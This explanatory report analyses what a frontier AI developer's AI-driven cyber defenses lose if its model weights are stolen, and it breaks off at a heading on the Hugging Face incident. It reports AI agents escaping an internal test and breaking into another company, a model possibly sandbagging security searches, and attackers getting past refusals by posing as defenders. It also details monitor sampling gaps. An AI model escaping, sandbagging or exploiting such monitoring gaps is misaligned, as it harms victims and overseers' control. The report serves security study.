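# What happens to a developer's AI-driven defenses when its model weights are stolen

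## What the defensive edge is and what stolen weights are

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use those models to defend their own computer systems. A model reads the company's code and looks for mistakes that an intruder could exploit. Other instances of it check new code before it goes live, or go through records of activity on the company's machines. As long as the developer's model is stronger than anything an attacker can run, the developer should find flaws that the attacker's tools miss, or find them sooner. That gain is the defensive edge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, states the general hope: AI systems pointed in the right direction are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.)

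The edge depends on a gap between two models, so it can shrink without the defender getting any worse. Suppose a program contains some number of flaws. The defender's model can find a set D of them and the attacker's model can find a set A. The part of the edge that comes from finding flaws is then

E = D \ A

meaning the flaws in D that are not also in A. The defender can fix these while the attacker still has no idea they exist. An attacker who steals the defender's model can, on paper, raise A until it covers D, and E is then empty. Practice is messier than this, because two runs of one model don't turn up exactly the same flaws and because a defender has more than a model to work with. Still, the subtraction explains why a developer's security can hang on a single file.

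### What developers do with their own models

The most straightforward use is finding flaws. An engineer puts the model inside a harness, the prompts, tools and program loop that turn it into a working agent. The agent reads the code, guesses where a mistake might lie, tries to trigger it and writes up what worked. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, described using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, to look for flaws in its own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it trains and tests AI agents. By late August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was also telling unreleased models to try to break out of its virtualization stack (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) so that engineers could patch whatever the models found. Anthropic acknowledged in the April document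 that the method works only if the model isn't secretly holding back on the search.

Models also review code changes. At Anthropic, a Claude model checks proposed changes to the shared codebase for common errors, obvious security holes, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and what it actually does. Human reviewers read the code too, and automatic tests check rules such as "these two machines must not be able to communicate". The model's review matters mostly for infrastructure code, because researchers merge their experimental code into the main codebase less consistently.

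Anthropic's staff run large numbers of AI agents, and other Claude models read the logs of what those agents did. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, gives the sampling rates. One monitor reads all the written reasoning of the most common coding agents. A second monitor, which also sees the prompts, reads 25% of those agents' consequential actions but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

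Monitors at this scale produce far more alerts than people can read, so models also sort the alerts. In the April version of the system, a second stage discarded 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor had flagged. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 agent transcripts a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, and the stage passed on four of them. Five is a tiny sample, and Anthropic called the evaluation simple.

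The models doing this work are often not the strongest. In April, the code reviewer and the log monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the work of agents running on Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model. A developer's AI defenses therefore depend on several sets of weights, and a thief might get one without the others.

### Weights, access and distillation

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Given a text x, it computes a probability for every word fragment y that could come next:

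p_θ(y | x)

The symbol θ stands for the model weights, the long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts well. The rest of the program is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding those numbers. The weights contain what the model has learned about software, languages or hacking.

A stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original because copying a file leaves every number unchanged, and the same numbers in the same computation give the same probabilities. The copy doesn't wear out and can run without the developer's servers, though it needs a lot of specialized hardware.

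Model weights are large files, and developers use that size to slow down thieves. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte and caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. Transferring it over a line that carries 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about six months, giving the security team that long to notice it.

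Stealing access to a model is a different crime from stealing its weights and has a different remedy. Most customers never hold the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and an intruder with a stolen password or API key (the code that identifies a paying program) does the same. The developer can cancel the key, as Anthropic did in April 2026 within 90 minutes of learning that contractors had used one to reach Mythos Preview. A developer can also add safeguards to a model it hosts by training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts.

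A model's trained refusals are the only safeguard stored in its weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally, with broader blocking filters, and in August offered Mythos 5 by invitation through its Project Glasswing. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the same model as Mythos 5, without Fable 5's filters. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

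Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without an outside provider's safety filters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but according to The Record, the hosted models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack code. The security team switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and ran it on its own machines, where no outside filter could block the work. A thief with stolen weights would have the same freedom, with a much stronger model.

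Distillation is a third route, and it needs no break-in at all. The copier sends a model many prompts x₁, x₂, and so on, collects the answers y₁, y₂, and trains a model of its own, with weights φ, to make those answers as probable as possible:

maximize Σ log q_φ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The result is a different model that imitates the original on the kinds of prompts the copier sent, as far as its own size and prior training allow. It can come close to the original on some tasks and stay far behind on others.

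According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Coding and hacking are also the skills that make up the defensive edge. To make the transcripts less useful for training, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the commentary that the main model writes between its actions. When Anthropic trained test models on the altered transcripts, the gains in coding and hacking fell clearly, while the biology results were mixed. Anthropic described the defense as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately working around it. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details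 how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Stolen access, distillation and weight theft each damage the defensive edge differently. Stolen access gives an attacker the full model until the developer notices, and distillation gives a permanent but partial imitation. Only weight theft gives the attacker the full model permanently, where the developer can't see how it is used.

### How well developers guard the file

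*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, is the usual standard for measuring how well a developer protects its weights. It proposes five security levels, each tied to the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and level 5 covers their operations against top-priority targets.

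Anthropic's stated aim is near the third of these levels. Its security program for weights covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover state attackers who can chain together new zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a fix exists) or what the company calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which presumably includes a fair number of the people who work on the models. In its August risk report, the company added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard.

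The report lists ten controls. For instance, a second employee has to approve any access to the weights, only approved programs can run on staff computers, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of them. According to ai.rud.is, readers can't tell which six.

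The same report gives reasons to expect the job to get harder. New data centers come online with different levels of security, and attackers' abilities improve faster than defenses mature. Each step that makes a hosted model harder to misuse, such as stricter customer checks or the anti-distillation measures, also makes stealing the file more attractive by comparison. This puts developers in a difficult position, because the steps are still worth taking.

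In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security push that took priority over research where necessary, on the grounds that Mythos was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic says the results include fewer people and programs with standing access to weights, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their previous work.

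Seven months after that push began, Anthropic still judged its security too weak for its next model. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei says that the company wanted a higher standard than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one lay behind the decision.

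After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased prototype involved (Fortune, 2026). This was a response to a single model's behavior and is little evidence of how the company guards its weights in general.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's current weights has been publicly confirmed. Weaker models leaked in earlier years. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers, spread over a file-sharing network about a week after their release. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases, someone passed on a file that the developer had already shared outside the company, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a guarded system would resist theft.

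Intruders have recently come closer. In May 2026 attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and used it to reach two OpenAI employees' devices and take some credentials from code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). In the July incident the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which also read 956 stored secrets inside the company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

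The lack of a confirmed theft is only somewhat reassuring, because a careful thief could go undetected. A state that had stolen a model would have good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee mentions that exposure would have diplomatic consequences and that developers would likely tighten security in response, which might prevent a second theft. If the thief released the model or sold access to it, the developer could probably recognize it, for example by having trained it to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. The developer would have no such chance if the thief used the model privately on its own hardware.

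It also means that no outsider has observed a developer's defenses operating after a theft. The evidence has to come from similar situations: models whose weights anyone can download, repeated runs of a single model on the same code, and pairs of models that make the same mistakes.

If an attacker steals a developer's best model and runs it on machines the developer can't see, three questions follow. The first is how much of the defensive edge is left, given that the developer still has the model too. The second is whether the code reviewers and log monitors that the developer built on that model share its blind spots, and so would miss an attack that the stolen copy classifies as harmless. The third is whether the theft also makes other developers easier to attack, since they rely on much of the same software and, in some cases, on each other's models.

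## How large the edge is while only defenders have the model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of organizations for defensive work and withheld it from everyone else. For a few months, some defenders had a stronger model than attackers could easily get, which is the situation a theft would end. Software companies publish many of the flaws they fix, so outsiders can count what these defenders did with their lead. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, did the counting. (Thomas Mosk works at Queen Mary University of London.)

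### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the program of that name on April 7, lists twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got access. Members could use the model on their own code and on open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company opened the program to about 150 more organizations.

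Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from using its models. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for a bounty, also got no access. They had to use public models, and as far as anyone knows, attackers did too.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws by the time of the launch. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers had had as long as defenders to find these flaws.

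### How far ahead the model was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Taking over the whole simulated network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview did it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would get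 through a well-defended one.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared several models on two other tests. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine together with the patch that fixes it. The score depends on how powerful an attack the model can build from them. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in percent:

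| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai, China | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles, by a margin that chance could explain. Neither test covers searching a large codebase for flaws that nobody has pointed out, which is the work that matters most for the defensive edge. CAISI also ran the American models with their developers' outside filters switched off. With those filters on, ordinary customers got less hacking help from GPT-5.5 than its score suggests, so the practical gap between Glasswing members and everyone else was probably wider than the gap between the models.

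The lead was brief, though. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 had in February. AISI estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

### What the firms with access found

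Mosk used all 176,384 CVEs (publicly listed software vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier) from January 2024 through October 2026. Each entry lists whose product the flaw affected and when it became public, and other public records often show who found it.

A simple before-and-after count would mislead, because public models also improved during 2026. Mosk therefore compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model at any point. The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, and the estimate is a difference between two changes:

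β = Δ log(1 + N) at Glasswing firms − Δ log(1 + N) at comparison firms

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and Δ is the average change from before access to after it. With logarithms, the comparison measures proportional growth, so the same percentage increase counts equally for a firm with 100 disclosures a month and a firm with five.

Mosk's β of 0.784 implies that the Glasswing firms disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown like the Chinese firms'. They had been disclosing 29 a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm each month. The 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 0.38 to 1.19, or from a rise of about half to more than a tripling.

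High-impact flaws increased most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Flaws that take some understanding of what the software is supposed to do, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those an automatic test can confirm. The extra flaws don't look like a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

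It is less clear how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding flaws, but they account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. Some of those people may have worked for other Glasswing members, and firms don't always credit their own teams. Still, part of the increase probably came from researchers using public AI tools.

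Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no less likely to be active. Part of the drop may continue a trend that began in 2025. If the shift is real, companies that never had the model got some of the benefit. The Glasswing firms lost some attention from researchers who knew their code, although newcomers more than made up for the loss in numbers.

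Vendors kept up with fixes, at least for flaws that became public. For reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, Mosk could rule out a slowdown in fixes of more than about 13%. However, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most were still undisclosed, so the public counts probably understate how many the model found.

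### What attackers did with the new disclosures

Attackers also learn where to look from every published flaw, and many users are slow to install patches, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Over three months, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

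Relative to a second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, the three-month share fell by about two thirds, but the one-month change was not significant. Mosk treats the decline as suggestive because the data include only 13 Glasswing firms.

The number of exploited flaws did not change, which matters more for security. The share is a fraction:

share exploited = flaws that attackers exploited / flaws disclosed

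Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same, the share drops to about 0.9% even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution.

The number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products did not go down after the launch, though it should have if the firms had been beating attackers to flaws the attackers were about to use. But attackers had probably prepared most of the year's early zero-days before the launch, and these firms see only about four a month. The comparison also covers only two months of disclosures after the launch, April and May. It can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

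Attackers could have used many of the added flaws. Researchers published working exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws about as often as before, relative to flaws at the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. A stolen copy of a strong model could increase that capacity.

### How well the estimate holds up

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison:

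| Comparison | Period | β | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | 0.784 | +119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for the Glasswing firms' own trend | Jan 2024–Sep 2026 | 0.687 | +99% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the release of Opus 4.6 | Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Oct 2025–May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

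Reassuringly, the method finds no effect for the pretend launch, where there shouldn't be one. No single organization drives the result either. When each is left out in turn, the estimate ranges from 0.691 (without Google) to 0.872 (without the Linux Foundation).

The 63% figure exists because Chinese firms were barred from every Anthropic model. Mosk's adjustment for the February release of Opus 4.6 attributes part of the gain to that model. The adjustment probably subtracts too much of the gain, because it also includes March, when the launch partners already had Mythos Preview.

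The 40% figure may be the closest estimate of what Mythos Preview added beyond the best public models, because the large non-Chinese firms could use those models. But it covers only April and May, before the biggest increases. The comparison group may also include firms that had access to Mythos. One of its 26 firms, Cloudflare, tested Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories, apparently before the June expansion, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*. Other firms in the group could be among the 40-odd organizations that Anthropic never named, which would pull the estimate down.

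Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because their software is widely used, and such firms might have searched harder for flaws in 2026 anyway. The Chinese firms are not a close match for them. The 27 that Mosk identified by name averaged five disclosures a month before the launch, against 29 for a Glasswing firm, and Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If China had tightened its rules in April, the Glasswing effect would look too large. Mosk found no sign of that, since flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month. The data also don't show whether users installed the fixes.

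Glasswing also brought free credits and, presumably, a good deal of management attention. Mosk's comparison can't separate these from the model.

### The case for a smaller edge

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) recalls that Mythos found only one security problem, of low severity, in its first scan of curl. According to an earlier post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, someone with access to the model scanned 178,000 lines of code for the project, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team rejected three as false alarms and judged a fourth to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing and that the model was perhaps a little better than earlier tools.

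Over the preceding eight to ten months, AI scanners from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, so Mythos could find only the bugs that remained. The project had confirmed roughly 30 vulnerabilities for 2026 by about the end of May. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts the figure at 81 by November. Many of the later ones were probably in the code when Mythos scanned it, and it missed them. However, Mythos scanned the code only once, and the maintainers had no chance to try other prompts.

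Curl's experience is compatible with Mosk's results, which are averages across very different codebases. Before the launch, the Linux Foundation, whose code is also open for anyone to scan, had 9 disclosures a month. That rose to 13 in April and May and fell back to about 9 over the summer. But the edge isn't always small when outsiders can read the code. Much of Chrome and Android is open source too, and Google's disclosures rose from 70 a month to 671.

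Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, raised a broader objection in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He argued that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that the harness and the security expertise built into it matter more than the model's raw ability. AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the function containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted the flaw. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one worked out the whole problem.

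The test skips the hardest part of the job. Roughly,

P(find a flaw) = P(look at the right code) × P(recognize the flaw there)

and AISLE supplied the right code. A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this point, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each. Three models reported a vulnerability every time, and only one never did. Fort acknowledged that the experiments didn't show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own, and took the false alarms as further evidence that the surrounding system matters.

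AISLE's record is better evidence for Fort's view. Its system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities in one OpenSSL security release. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the company combines commercial models with open-source ones it has tuned itself. But Mosk's results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument. The Glasswing firms already had some of the best security teams in the industry, and their disclosures still jumped when the new model arrived. A good system can find many vulnerabilities with a weaker model, but it seems to find more with a better one.

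In several of these sources, the model's lead was larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, said that older models found many of the same bugs but often couldn't work out how to exploit them. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that in independent tests, GLM-5.2 was competitive at detecting flaws but weaker than the Mythos models at writing exploits. None of AISLE's small models came up with Mythos Preview's method for exploiting FreeBSD, which was to deliver an oversized attack in 15 pieces. Defenders need to write exploits less often than attackers do.

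The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws that became public in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck attributed only 126 CVEs to Glasswing, and attackers had exploited one. At a rate of 1.3%, we would expect one or two exploited flaws among 126, so that single case doesn't show whether attackers exploit Glasswing's finds more or less often than other flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing ran for only part of the period.

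VulnCheck's unchanged rate is compatible with Mosk's falling one because they come from different comparisons. VulnCheck compared AI-found flaws with all flaws, regardless of who made the software, while Mosk compared the same firms before and after they got a particular model. In both, attackers seem never to use most of the flaws AI finds. Defenders with the model therefore seem to have a large edge in finding flaws but, so far, a much smaller one in preventing attacks.

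### What a theft could undo

Mosk measured what happens when only defenders have the model. Glasswing enlarged the set of flaws defenders can find (D) and left the set attackers can find (A) roughly unchanged. Stealing the weights would instead enlarge A, by an amount nobody has measured.

The study gives a rough upper limit for one kind of loss. Thirteen firms with about 36 extra disclosures each per month make about 470 a month. These flaws probably wouldn't have been found and published without access to the model, so they are the most likely to lose their secrecy if an attacker gets it too. A theft couldn't bring back flaws that the firms had already fixed, except on unpatched machines. The limit covers only flaws in the public record, so it leaves out the thousands that partners had found but not yet disclosed, any that a thief finds and the defenders miss, and whatever the thief gains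 in writing exploits.

The study provides very little evidence about an AI developer's own systems. Anthropic's public disclosures rose from about one a month before the launch to three just after it. But those flaws were in products that customers use, and companies rarely publish flaws in the internal systems that protect their weights.

Other models also began to catch up without any known theft. The filtered Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, according to mythos.one, a personal website. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5. In Mosk's data, the Glasswing firms still had a wide lead over the Chinese firms in September. That was too early to see what happens to the lead once the other side has a comparable model, because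 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and new findings usually take weeks to reach the public record.

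## What the attacker gains with the weights and what the developer keeps

Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview as soon as they had access, because Anthropic supplied the machines and software that ran it. A thief who copies the weights gets only a file. To use it in an attack, the thief also needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model, software to run it, a harness, and people who can operate them. A government could get all four, but its hardware would limit how many copies of the model it could run at once.

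### Running a stolen copy

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and the chips have to reread a large part of the weights for each fragment. Ordinary disks are far too slow for this, so the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips, and no single chip has enough to hold them. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1.128 terabytes of this memory, according to longform.social, which describes the server as the most powerful machine for running models that Chinese companies can use under US export controls.

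Suppose the thief keeps a fifth of the memory free for the texts the model is working on. The number of servers needed for one copy is then

n = ⌈W / (0.8 × 1.128)⌉

where W is the size of the weights in terabytes and the brackets mean rounding up.

We can roughly estimate a server's price from the cost of a data center. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had a capital cost of $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and mainly adds memory, so a server with eight H200s would cost about $630,000 at this rate.

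| Size of weights | Servers per copy | Rough cost per copy | Copies on hardware equal to Horinger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2 | $1.3 million | 5,000 |
| 2 TB | 3 | $1.9 million | 3,400 |
| 5 TB | 6 | $3.8 million | 1,700 |
| 10 TB | 12 | $7.6 million | 840 |

The table's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Anthropic says only that its weights take up several terabytes. Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, which have a different balance of speed and memory, and smuggled Nvidia chips might cost more. A thief could also save money by storing each weight with fewer digits, which shrinks the file but can make the model slightly worse.

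One copy can run many agents at the same time. The chips read a piece of the weights, apply it to a whole batch of texts, and move on to the next piece. The number of agents depends on the memory left over:

agents per copy ≈ (M − W) / k

A two-terabyte model on three servers leaves about 1.4 terabytes of memory free. If each agent needed 10 gigabytes for its own text, the stolen copy could run about 140 agents at once, though each would work more slowly than it would alone.

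The July attack on Hugging Face suggests how many agents a serious operation might use. METR, an institute that tests AI models, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Even if all 700 had been active at once, six copies of our two-terabyte model could have run them on about $11 million of hardware. If each agent needed 50 gigabytes, the hardware would cost about $50 million. A state could easily afford either. A criminal group might manage a single copy, since the three servers it runs on would draw only about 50 kilowatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing.

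The thief also needs software that splits the model across dozens of chips and converts text into the numbered fragments the model works with. Banerjee notes that the weights reveal the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but little else about how the developer built it. However, a thief who could steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too, possibly including the software it uses to run the model.

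That software might not run on the thief's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so a Chinese thief without enough Nvidia chips would have to do some adapting. This would probably cause little more than a delay, because Huawei already supplies Horinger with servers meant for training and running large models.

The thief could probably adapt a public harness, although a poor one would waste some of the model's ability. In July, investigators at Hugging Face thought the attacker's software looked like a harness for security research.

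Agents also reduce the number of skilled people an attack requires. No human directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the agents did interfere with each other's work. OpenAI quotes a message in which one agent wrote that another group's constant uploads were blocking its work and that the group had ignored requests to pause. A state's hacking unit would have experienced operators, and a few of them could have resolved this conflict.

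### How far computing limits a state

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 would then have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The gap will probably grow for a while. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about three quarters more than in August 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow almost sixfold over the same 18 months.

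China's supply of new chips is also limited. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The shortage is worse for the fast memory that holds the weights. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's lead in usable memory at 73 to 1 in 2026, narrowing to 11 to 1 in 2028. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference with smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented in nearby countries. Parekh writes in a newsletter post, *AI* (2026), that the US government and American AI companies moved in November to close off both sources.

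China could still run a stolen model. Hardware equal to Horinger's could hold hundreds or thousands of copies, far more than an attack like July's would need. The chip shortage would matter more in a long search for flaws, where the side with more chips could scan more code.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total computing at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 21 times Horinger's. With the same model on both sides and every chip in use, OpenAI could scan 21 times as much code as a thief with all of Horinger. In practice, a developer needs most of its chips to serve customers and train new models. The share of its computing that OpenAI would have to spend on defense just to match this thief is

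s = 81,000 / 1,700,000 ≈ 4.8%

That would be a large commitment for a security team. The thief would also have other uses for its computing, since Horinger probably serves many kinds of customers. But an attacker can stop searching after finding one good way in, while the developer has to keep looking for all of them. The developer's computing advantage is therefore real but probably much smaller than 21 to 1.

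Limited hardware also makes a thief less likely to sell access to the model and more likely to use it privately. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

### What the developer no longer controls or sees

A thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The stolen file also lacks other restraints, such as the developer's harness and system prompt (standing instructions). After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, a hacking test. Using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of these attempts more than a hundredfold.

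The harness and the prompt are separate from the weights, so whoever runs a stolen copy can leave them out. But the result concerns a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, so it provides little evidence of how well ChatGPT's safeguards would hold up against a person deliberately trying to get past them.

The loss of monitoring may matter more. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the affected organizations. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers got around the model's refusals partly by pretending to work for a security firm doing defensive tests.

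The refusals failed in that case, and Anthropic caught the attackers because it could see their accounts' activity. If the same group had run a stolen copy in its own data center, Anthropic would have had no accounts to watch or ban, and the victims would have had to discover the attacks themselves. Anthropic would also have learned nothing about the group's methods that it could use to improve its filters.

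Developers don't see everything even on their own services. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that direct attempts to copy a model through its answers may be simple enough to stop, but copiers who buy other people's conversations with the model are harder to catch. Those conversations still pass through the developer's servers at some point, whereas conversations with a stolen copy never do.

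### The Hugging Face incident

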